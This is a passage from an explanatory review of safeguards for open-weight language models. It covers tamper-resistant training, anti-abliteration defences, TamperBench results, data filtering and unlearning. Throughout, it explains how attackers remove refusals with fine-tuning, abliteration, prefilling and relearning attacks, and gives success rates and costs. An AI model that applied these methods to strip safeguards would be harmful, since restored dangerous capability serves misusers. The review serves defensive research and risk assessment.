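λ₁ × (average of L_safe(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

L_safe is small when the attacked copy still behaves safely. L_useful is small when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and keeps roughly its original activations on that text. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to set how much each goal counts.

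Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects attack(θ) would require tracing the change through all 64 steps. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, finds the change that would make the attacked copy safer, and applies that change to the original. This is an approximation, because changing the original weights would also change the shift.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_safe. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the simulated attacker's own loss as large as possible, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually held the attacker back at every step. For refusals, they instead rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

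The first version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 test attacks. A later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, based on 26 attacks. In the later version, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions without a defence and 28.1% with TAR (guessing would score 25%). After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with two existing unlearning methods rose to 61.3% and 64.9%. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points.

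TAR's developers reported much weaker results for refusals than for knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Disrupting harmful representations

Two other defences try to disrupt the way a model processes harmful requests internally, so that an attacker has less to recover.

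Representation noising trains the model until its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. Its developers, Rosati and colleagues, reported in 2024 that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that an attacker who made larger updates to the weights could break the defence.

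Researchers developed circuit breakers mainly to stop jailbreaks. The method trains the model until its activations on harmful inputs are at right angles to the ones it originally produced. The later layers then no longer receive the activations they had learned to turn into a harmful answer.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers resisted jailbreaks before tampering. After fine-tuning, 84.8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the same model without the defence. The figure for representation noising was 74.5%, but that test used an older Llama 2 model, so the comparison isn't fair. Tamirisa and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but later tests by other teams support the same conclusion.

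### Making harmful training backfire

A self-destructing model gets worse at everything when someone trains it to be harmful. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 and tried it on an older type of language model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) explains how SEAM, a defence from 2025, applies the idea to current models.

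SEAM relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. To reduce a loss, training moves the weights a small distance η in the opposite direction. Suppose an attacker does this with the gradient for harmful answers, g_harm. If g_ordinary is the gradient for ordinary text, then

change in the loss on ordinary text ≈ −η × (g_ordinary · g_harm)

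When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on harmful answers also makes the model slightly better at ordinary text. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposing directions. With g_harm = (3, 1) and g_ordinary = (−2, 1), the dot product is −5, so a training step of η = 0.01 on harmful answers raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.05. SEAM also directly trains the model to be bad at harmful answers and good at refusing.

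SEAM was meant to ensure that harmful fine-tuning would inevitably ruin the model. But the formula is accurate only close to the released weights, and both gradients change as training continues. It also doesn't apply to attacks that don't follow a gradient, such as abliteration.

### Defences aimed at abliteration

To protect a model against abliteration, a developer can try to make its refusal direction harder to find, or train the model to refuse without it. Young collected several such defences in his study of newer models. The results in the table come from the people who developed the defences.

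| Defence | How it should work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the refusal direction removed | The model learns to refuse without it | Attack success fell from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B |
| Removing the direction at random during fine-tuning | The model learns to rebuild its refusal | Attack success fell by about 95% |
| Extended refusals | The refusal signal is spread over many tokens | Refusals fell by at most 10% under abliteration, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models |
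| Decoy directions | The attacker's calculation finds the wrong direction | Attack success fell from 88.7% to 18% on Llama 3 8B |
| Decoy answers | The stripped model answers hazardous requests falsely | Most such answers became false |

These effects are large, but they come from tests against the usual form of abliteration. Young warns that a defence built around hiding a direction may lose its value once attackers stop looking for one. The optimisation method in his study already works without a direction. As far as Young's review shows, nobody has published a test of that method on these defences, and the models he edited were ordinary releases.

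There is also some doubt about what the training does inside a model. Young cites a study of a 7B model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it still depended on only a few directions. An attacker who searches every layer would probably find it again.

Unlike the other defences, decoy answers let an attacker remove the refusals, but the stripped model then gives useless answers to hazardous requests. An attacker who can't check the answers might not notice, but anyone who tested the model on hazardous questions with known answers could discover the problem and switch to another model. The defence would also mislead a researcher with a good reason to ask.

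### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues retested representation noising and TAR, using the models their developers had published. They chose these two defences partly because the developers had specified which attacks they should withstand. The retests mostly stayed within those limits.

Qi and colleagues repeated the developers' test of representation noising with the same weights, data, software, settings and scoring, but shuffled the training examples into a random order. The developers had switched shuffling off, so every run of their attack had gone exactly the same way. Qi and colleagues ran the shuffled version five times with different random orders, and this change alone made the defence fail in some runs. They found the same problem with TAR.

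The results could also change greatly if the researchers used a different program for the same fine-tuning, adjusted how the size of the updates varied over time, or altered the format of the test questions. None of these minor changes requires a new idea, and an attacker might make any of them by accident.

Both defences looked strong because their developers tested a narrow set of attacks. That narrow testing doesn't suggest dishonesty. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks whenever one broke an early version of TAR, and they reported that the finished version was less reliable against LoRA and some unfamiliar settings. The later version of their paper, which makes a more modest claim, cites Qi and colleagues' study and thanks several of the researchers behind it for discussions.

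The wider review by Casper and colleagues found that the best defences withstood at most several hundred fine-tuning steps in outside tests. The gap between this result and developers' claims is a little smaller than it seems, because the review counts those claims in examples, and a single step usually uses many examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples, close to the 10,000 claimed for representation noising. The original claim for TAR was 5,000 steps, which can be compared directly and was roughly ten times too high.

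Even 5,000 steps might not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are less sure whether attackers would struggle to find enough training data. Attackers who want to remove refusals seem unlikely to have that problem, since Volkov reused data from earlier projects.

### TamperBench

Disagreements about individual defences are hard to settle when every team uses its own attacks and scoring. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR, circuit breakers and training with the refusal direction removed.

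They attacked each model in nine ways, which did not include abliteration. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, which a well-meaning user might do. Six were fine-tuning on harmful data, including several forms of the jailbreak-tuning that Murphy and colleagues had developed. The ninth altered the model's activations as it ran, without changing its weights.

For each combination of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 different settings, or 7,560 trials in all. Hossain and colleagues kept the setting that gave the highest StrongREJECT score without costing the model too much ability:

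worst case = highest StrongREJECT score, provided that MMLU-Pro after the attack ≥ 0.9 × MMLU-Pro before

This condition excludes attacks that severely damage the model's capabilities. When the researchers dropped it, the highest harmfulness score for one attack on Qwen3 8B came from a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model would agree to almost any request but give little useful help.

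All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the models, and its best form averaged 0.84. But ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, so the result hardly depends on the newer technique.

TAR did best among the five defended models, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. This damage may also explain part of the drop in harmfulness, since vague or unconvincing answers score lower on StrongREJECT. Few developers would release a model that had lost more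 than half its MMLU-Pro score in return for such a small improvement.

Another defended model used CRL, an extension of circuit breakers. It did no better than the undefended model against malicious attacks, with both averaging 0.85. But after fine-tuning on harmless data, it scored 0.26, better than the undefended model's 0.35. A defence that fails against attackers may therefore still help ordinary users avoid weakening a model's refusals by accident.

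Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to two Llama models and one Qwen model, all with 8 billion parameters. On the two models with safety training, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the attacks still worked. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

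These defences may have had poor settings, or their developers may have intended them for weaker attackers. The researchers checked both possibilities with two of the defences. They limited the attack to 64 steps, with only 2% of the training data harmful, and then searched for the defence settings that worked best against this weaker attack. The results improved, most of all for Booster, which also trains against simulated harmful fine-tuning. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on one of the Llama models.

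The weakened attack resembles what might happen when a company fine-tunes a model on customer data that includes a little harmful material, so Booster could be useful there. But someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards has no reason to accept either of that attack's limits. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defence setting tested.

There is less evidence for large models. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary attacks on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but tested no defences at those sizes. The attacks scored 0.86 to 0.93, similar to the scores on smaller models. TAR and SEAM might work better on larger models, which have more room to separate harmful behaviour from everything else, but no test has shown this.

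### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM both assume an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues pointed out in May 2026 that this assumption makes sense if the attacker has to teach the model something harmful, but a pretrained model already contains much of what the attacker wants, so abliteration may be enough.

They tested abliteration on Llama 3.1 8B with and without each defence, using three public lists of harmful requests. Without any attack, at most 2% of requests succeeded on the SEAM model. After abliteration, 73%, 96% and 93% succeeded on the three lists, compared with 85%, 97% and 97% on the undefended model, so SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the lists.

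TAR held up better, although it is hard to tell by how much. It clearly made abliteration less effective but didn't prevent it. These figures all come from the second version of the paper, whose tables are inconsistent about TAR. In the main table, abliteration succeeded on 26%, 62% and 33% of requests from the three lists, while an appendix gives 26%, 68% and 77%. The 77% is more believable than the 33% because the appendix also reports that 20 randomly chosen edits were enough to reach 66% on that list, and trying more edits can't lower the total. A further experiment with a different automatic judge gave 83% for the first list instead of 26%.

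All these rates are higher than a single stripped copy would achieve, because Kuo and colleagues edited each model in up to 96 ways and counted a request as successful if any edited version answered it harmfully. On one list of requests, one randomly chosen edit of the SEAM model succeeded on 4%, 20 edits on 49%, and all 96 on 96%. An attacker with a private machine can try many edits and would choose them better than at random, but someone who downloads a ready-made copy gets only one.

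The team also tried prefilling, which means writing the first few words of a compliant reply and letting the model continue. On its own, this had little effect on the 8B models. It worked better on some smaller models, and raised the success rate from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model with SEAM. Prefilling requires no training and doesn't change the weights.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance, since people who run their own copies can instead manipulate prompts or activations, which takes far fewer resources. One of the three models it examines has a self-destructive defence, and another had safety measures built into its pretraining. Young cites a study of a 1.7B model in which the pretraining approach did comparatively well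 against abliteration.

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates the attack during training. At intervals, it abliterates the model at the layer where this does the most damage, then changes the original weights so that the abliterated version would be worse at producing harmful answers. On a 1B Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. ART is recent, and these results come from its designers.

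### Slowing down the attacker's training

Other defences try to make fine-tuning extremely slow rather than impossible. Kuo and colleagues list several, which reshape the weights so that training makes little progress. Rosati and colleagues, who had developed representation noising, proposed one called spectral deformation in 2025. In 2026 they published a paper on the limits of controlling the convergence rate, the speed at which training approaches its goal.

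A model with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show both the idea and a weakness in it. Suppose the attacker wants to bring both weights to zero, and the loss is

L = ½(au² + bv²), with a much larger than b

Each training step multiplies u by (1 − ηa) and v by (1 − ηb), where η sets the step size. If η is more than 2/a, u grows with every step and training fails. The attacker therefore has to keep η small, for example at 1/a. This brings u to zero in one step but multiplies v by 1 − b/a at each step. When a is 10 times b, removing 90% of v takes 22 steps. When a is 1,000 times b, it takes about 2,300. A defender who can raise the ratio of a to b from 10 to 1,000 without changing the model's answers makes the attack about a hundred times longer.

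The attacker can reverse this by changing the units. If w = v√(b/a), the loss becomes ½a(u² + w²), and a single step brings both weights to zero. The attacker needs to know the ratio b/a, but can estimate it by measuring how the loss responds to changes in the weights, which are public. Common training software already adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which removes part of the difficulty. In a real model, the distortion could involve complicated combinations of billions of weights and would be harder to undo, but one capable person could still do the calculation and share it.

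No defence can stop an attacker who can afford to train their own model without safeguards, so Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who can spend a large fraction of the original training cost. Pretraining takes far more compute than several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and nothing in the theory so far rules out a defence that withstands attacks somewhere between the two. Casper and colleagues think that training against a wider variety of attacks, or for much longer, might help. They also raise the possibility that methods applied after pretraining cannot make some kinds of knowledge inaccessible.

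### Why one gap is enough

A defender must choose a safeguard before release and can't change it afterwards. Attackers can try every known method, wait for new ones, and keep whatever works best. A defence is therefore only as good as its result against the most effective attack, and its average result across attacks can be misleading.

If a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each of ten attack methods, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of stopping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real attacks aren't independent, since a model that resists one form of fine-tuning will often resist another. But abliteration and fine-tuning differ enough that protection against one may do little against the other, as Kuo and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B shows. The last column gives the higher of the two success rates.

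| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Attacker's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% | 76.8% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% | 67% |

ART alone protects well against abliteration but not at all against fine-tuning, so an attacker would fine-tune. An attacker facing TAR alone would abliterate. Encouragingly, the two can be combined, and together they protect best, but two-thirds of harmful requests still succeed.

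That figure also probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. The fine-tuning attack in this comparison was mild, since only a tenth of its training data was harmful, and TamperBench's stronger attacks got past every defence they were tested against. The table leaves out the optimisation method that Young found so effective on Gemma, as well as an attack that combines abliteration with fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other ways to change a model that researchers have yet to use deliberately against tamper-resistant models, such as merging it with another model, deleting some of its weights or compressing it.

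One attacker who removes a model's refusals can also share the modified copy with everyone else. To justify lowering a misuse estimate because of a defence, a developer would need to show that skilled outsiders, free to choose their own methods, had tried to produce a usable copy without refusals and failed. No defence for refusals has yet passed such a test.

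## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Safety training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to make the model comply. A developer can also try to release a model that lacks the knowledge.

Fine-tuning and abliteration can still remove a model's refusals, but removing them does not expose knowledge the model never learned. The attacker has to find the missing material and supply it, which takes computing power and some understanding of the subject.

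Developers have two ways to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. Unlearning tries to erase the knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning is much cheaper because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model, but it has often failed when people can change the weights.

### A filter that used less than 1% of training compute

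The main evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at EleutherAI, which publishes open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary data, and others learned from the same data without the documents that a filter had flagged as relevant to biological threats. The models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, so differences between them should come from the data.

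The full filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then assessed the rest, so that harmless articles that mentioned pathogens could stay. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs, which would cost roughly $14,000 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour.

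For most of the training, however, O'Brien and colleagues used a simpler filter that discarded every document the word list flagged, or 8.42% of the total. They applied the classifier only to the last 50 billion of one model's 550 billion training tokens. The simpler filter needs even less compute, but it discards many harmless documents.

The researchers measured what the models knew with the WMDP biology questions, the harmless proxy for weapons-related knowledge that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. The standard test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They kept only 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

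On that second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the ordinary model but better than models with circuit breakers, the defence that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Filtering did not appear to lower overall performance on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology.

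These models were weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the ordinary model could answer half of the standard WMDP biology questions, and they didn't train any of the models to follow instructions.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on two passes through the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance afterwards, and they withstood more than ten times as much training as models whose defences had been added after pretraining.

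Another test gives clearer evidence that the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge of biological threats. The researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated Wikipedia text, which can restore knowledge that a safeguard has suppressed but can't supply facts that were never learned. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change, while the same training quickly undid the circuit breakers.

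The attack was cheap to run. Each run of 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $170 at $5 per GPU-hour, or $17 per thousand steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

The data could be a bigger obstacle. WMDP reports spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, so a suitable collection of documents might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of an expert's time. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than WMDP's proxy material. Nobody has measured how good the data must be for such an attack to work, so the $200,000 is only a rough guide.

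The need for data to restore the missing knowledge protects mainly against beginners. Someone who can pick out the right documents and recognise errors in them already knows much of what they could have learned from the model. But one such person could post a restored copy for beginners to download, as people already do with models stripped of their safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and included the rewritten versions in the last phase of training. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

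### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model to add the missing knowledge, because the model can use information from a document pasted into its prompt or from a connected search tool.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the ordinary one. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

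This is a real limit on filtering, but it may be less serious than the test suggests. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so a correct answer shows only that the model can read the summary. They also point out that someone with a search tool could look up the information without the model. The test didn't measure whether a filtered model can help a beginner combine and apply several difficult papers, which matters more for misuse. A stronger model would presumably do this better, so filtering may protect less as models improve at working with long documents.

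### Why unlearning rarely lasts

Unlearning would avoid the expense of a new pretraining run if it really removed knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on a 7B model by comparing two unlearning methods with refusal training on the same hazardous topics. One of the two, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other text about the same. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

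| Protection | Before an attack | After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | After removing directions from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

The ten examples contained none of the knowledge in the test, so they couldn't have taught the model the answers. The attack in the last column, which resembles abliteration, brought the RMU model back to its original score without changing any weights. RMU worked much like a refusal, by adding something that kept the model from using its knowledge, and it was even easier to undo than the refusal training it was meant to improve on.

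Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out what real removal would require. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization began in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be no different from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The condition is then

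I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They chose facts that a model couldn't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining couldn't teach the model the facts in the test, so any that came back must have been in the weights all along. They reported the result as a ratio:

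recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge that Llama 3 8B had picked up in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, so most of that knowledge was still in the model. The rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% on a test with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

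Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more robust when researchers remove invented facts that they first taught the model by fine-tuning. This setup is convenient for experiments, but a developer needs to remove what the model learned in pretraining, so good results on invented facts are weak evidence that unlearning works on dangerous knowledge.

Other methods have done little better. According to Łucki and colleagues, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested eight ways to remove capabilities and found all of them vulnerable to some extent. The study concludes that even defences designed to resist tampering are easy to undo. *K-Bench* (2026) describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt or activations as the model runs. These give no protection in an open-weight release, since anyone with a copy of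 the model can run it without them.

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model, which could make successful unlearning look like a failure. The criticism is fair for attacks that train on the hazardous material itself, but it applies much less to Deeb and Roger's independent facts or to the ten harmless examples. The forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that only 40% to 47% of the answers recovered in its experiments looked genuine, while the rest came with contradictory reasoning or nonsense. Multiple-choice scores may therefore exaggerate how much usable knowledge an attacker gets back. This is a reason to run better tests, but unlearning shouldn't count as a safeguard until then.

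### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a possible way to make unlearning last. They trained a small model that knew English and Korean to imitate another that knew only English, until the two produced almost identical outputs. But when they then fine-tuned both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster, because its weights still held knowledge of Korean that its outputs had not shown.

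They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only one. This copy learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to imitate another, called distillation, seems to pass on a model's behaviour but not its hidden abilities. A developer could therefore make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, then distil that model into a new one.

Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They damaged the unlearned model and used distillation to repair it:

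damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N

Here N is a set of random numbers and β controls their size. The unlearned model is unchanged when α is 0 and entirely gone when α is 1. A larger α slowed relearning, but repairing the model then took more compute. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. Consistent with this, *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the distance between a model's original and unlearned weights helps predict how well it will resist relearning.

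The results were weaker on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. In tests with the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation, which used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's pretraining. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at full scale. *DUET* (2026) also combines unlearning with distillation, and its model resisted prompts to ignore its earlier instructions, which are a much weaker attack than fine-tuning.

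### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a mostly harmless article can include a dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Researchers measured the effect of filtering medical text out of the training data as a compute slowdown. If an ordinary model needs a thirtieth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the filtered model, the slowdown is 30 times. For the 1.8B models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers.

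The effect on resistance to fine-tuning was smaller. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each 1.8B model needed to reach the ordinary model's level. Compared with a model unlearned with RMU, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text, and the best version of token filtering needed 13 times as much.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a similar experiment with an added step called suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one suppression step made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text were needed to undo each method.

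| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. But every method still failed almost immediately. Even 2.09 million tokens is less than a hundredth of the 305 million in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

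The studies probably differ so much because they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a filtered model could predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A model can get closer to that level by learning the papers' vocabulary and style, without learning many medical facts. Their unfiltered models were also small and probably didn't know much medicine, so the filtered models had less to catch up on. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts, which is closer to what an attacker needs. Still, anyone who quotes their 300 million tokens as the strength of filtering in general should explain why a similar defence failed after 100,000 in another test.

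None of these experiments used a model above 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 400 times that size. Filtering had a bigger effect as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies in the prompt. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering very large datasets is difficult because it is expensive, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the data.

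Commercial models provide little evidence on how well filtering works. Several leading developers say that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how well this worked. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering had little effect in gpt-oss. Developers may also use "filtering" to mean removing other kinds of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future work. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore not enough to lower an estimate of the risk of biological misuse.

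### Which abilities a filter can remove

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to work out a specialised laboratory result by itself, so removing the papers that report it can leave a gap in the model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text or go along with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare information to be abusive. In some studies, models that had seen fewer examples of toxic text were easier to jailbreak, perhaps because they were worse at recognising it.

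The filter also has to remove enough of the surrounding subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole areas of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, while filtering out niche scientific topics doesn't. If the filter removes only one niche topic, the training data still covers related material, which probably makes the missing knowledge easier to add later.

Some developers of biological sequence models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, have left the sequences they considered most dangerous out of the training data. Outside researchers later restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the models on the excluded kind of data. That data was already available elsewhere in an organised form, so the researchers didn't have to do the laborious selection that a good collection of documents requires. The results for text models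 therefore shouldn't be applied to sequence models.

Cyber skills are harder to filter out because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A programmer who fixes a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and much of the text that explains this also teaches a model to write safe software. Removing all of that text makes the model worse at a job many customers want it to do. If the developer removes only the most openly malicious material, the model can probably still work out attacks from the rest. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate harmful cyber skills from ordinary programming ability.

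Unlearning has the same difficulty. Łucki and colleagues reported mainly their biology results because unlearning had lowered the models' cybersecurity scores much less than their biology scores, leaving little lost cybersecurity knowledge to recover.

Missing cyber skills are also easier to put back than missing biological knowledge. An attacker can often check whether code works by running it, then train the model on the attempts that succeed. Checking a biological procedure may take a laboratory and an expert. Isaac and Gervais's results suggest that a few hundred examples may be enough to improve a small model at security tasks.

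### What credit a filtered model earns

Filtering a model's training data can count as a partial safeguard against harms that depend on specialised scientific knowledge. The evidence is best for biology, and extending it to chemistry is reasonable but mostly untested. Filtering should count as a safeguard only against people who would struggle to find and judge the missing material, since a well-funded group with its own experts could assemble the data and pay for the training. This assessment should also be provisional, because most of the benefit would be lost if someone restored the missing knowledge to a single copy of the model and posted it online.

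To claim this credit, a developer should say what it filtered out and give skilled outsiders good data on the subject with which to fine-tune the model. The outsiders should then test the fine-tuned model on questions that it can't answer by guessing, both with and without relevant documents in the prompt. The most informative comparison is with an unfiltered model trained in the same way. Training a second full-sized model would be too expensive for most developers, but they could train smaller pairs of filtered and unfiltered models and check whether the gap between them holds as size increases.

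Filtering training data should not count by default as a safeguard against cyberattacks, or against harms such as harassment and encouragement to violence, which need little rare knowledge. An unlearned model should be treated like one that has only learned to refuse, unless its developer can show that the removed knowledge doesn't return after training on unrelated facts. Distillation after unlearning might eventually enable a large model to pass that test.

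Filtering also changes the capability that a risk estimate starts from. The evaluator has to remove any refusals, decide how much knowledge a realistic attacker could add back, and measure the model with that knowledge restored. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already free to download, attackers can use that instead, so filtering this one prevents little harm even if its missing knowledge is hard to restore.

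## Risk assessments that assume the safeguards are gone

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can remove its refusals and train it to be as dangerous as possible, as a capable attacker might after release. The developer can then assess that version instead of the one it plans to publish. Because the assessment doesn't rely on refusals, the developer doesn't have to predict how long they will last.

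OpenAI assessed the risks of gpt-oss in 2025 on the assumption that its safeguards were gone. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues note that other developers had estimated harm from recent open-weight releases by counting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. That method tests only the released version, which can be misleading. On long questions about creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but with its refusals removed and extra training, it scored above the approximate expert level of 20%.

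### The attacker OpenAI imagined

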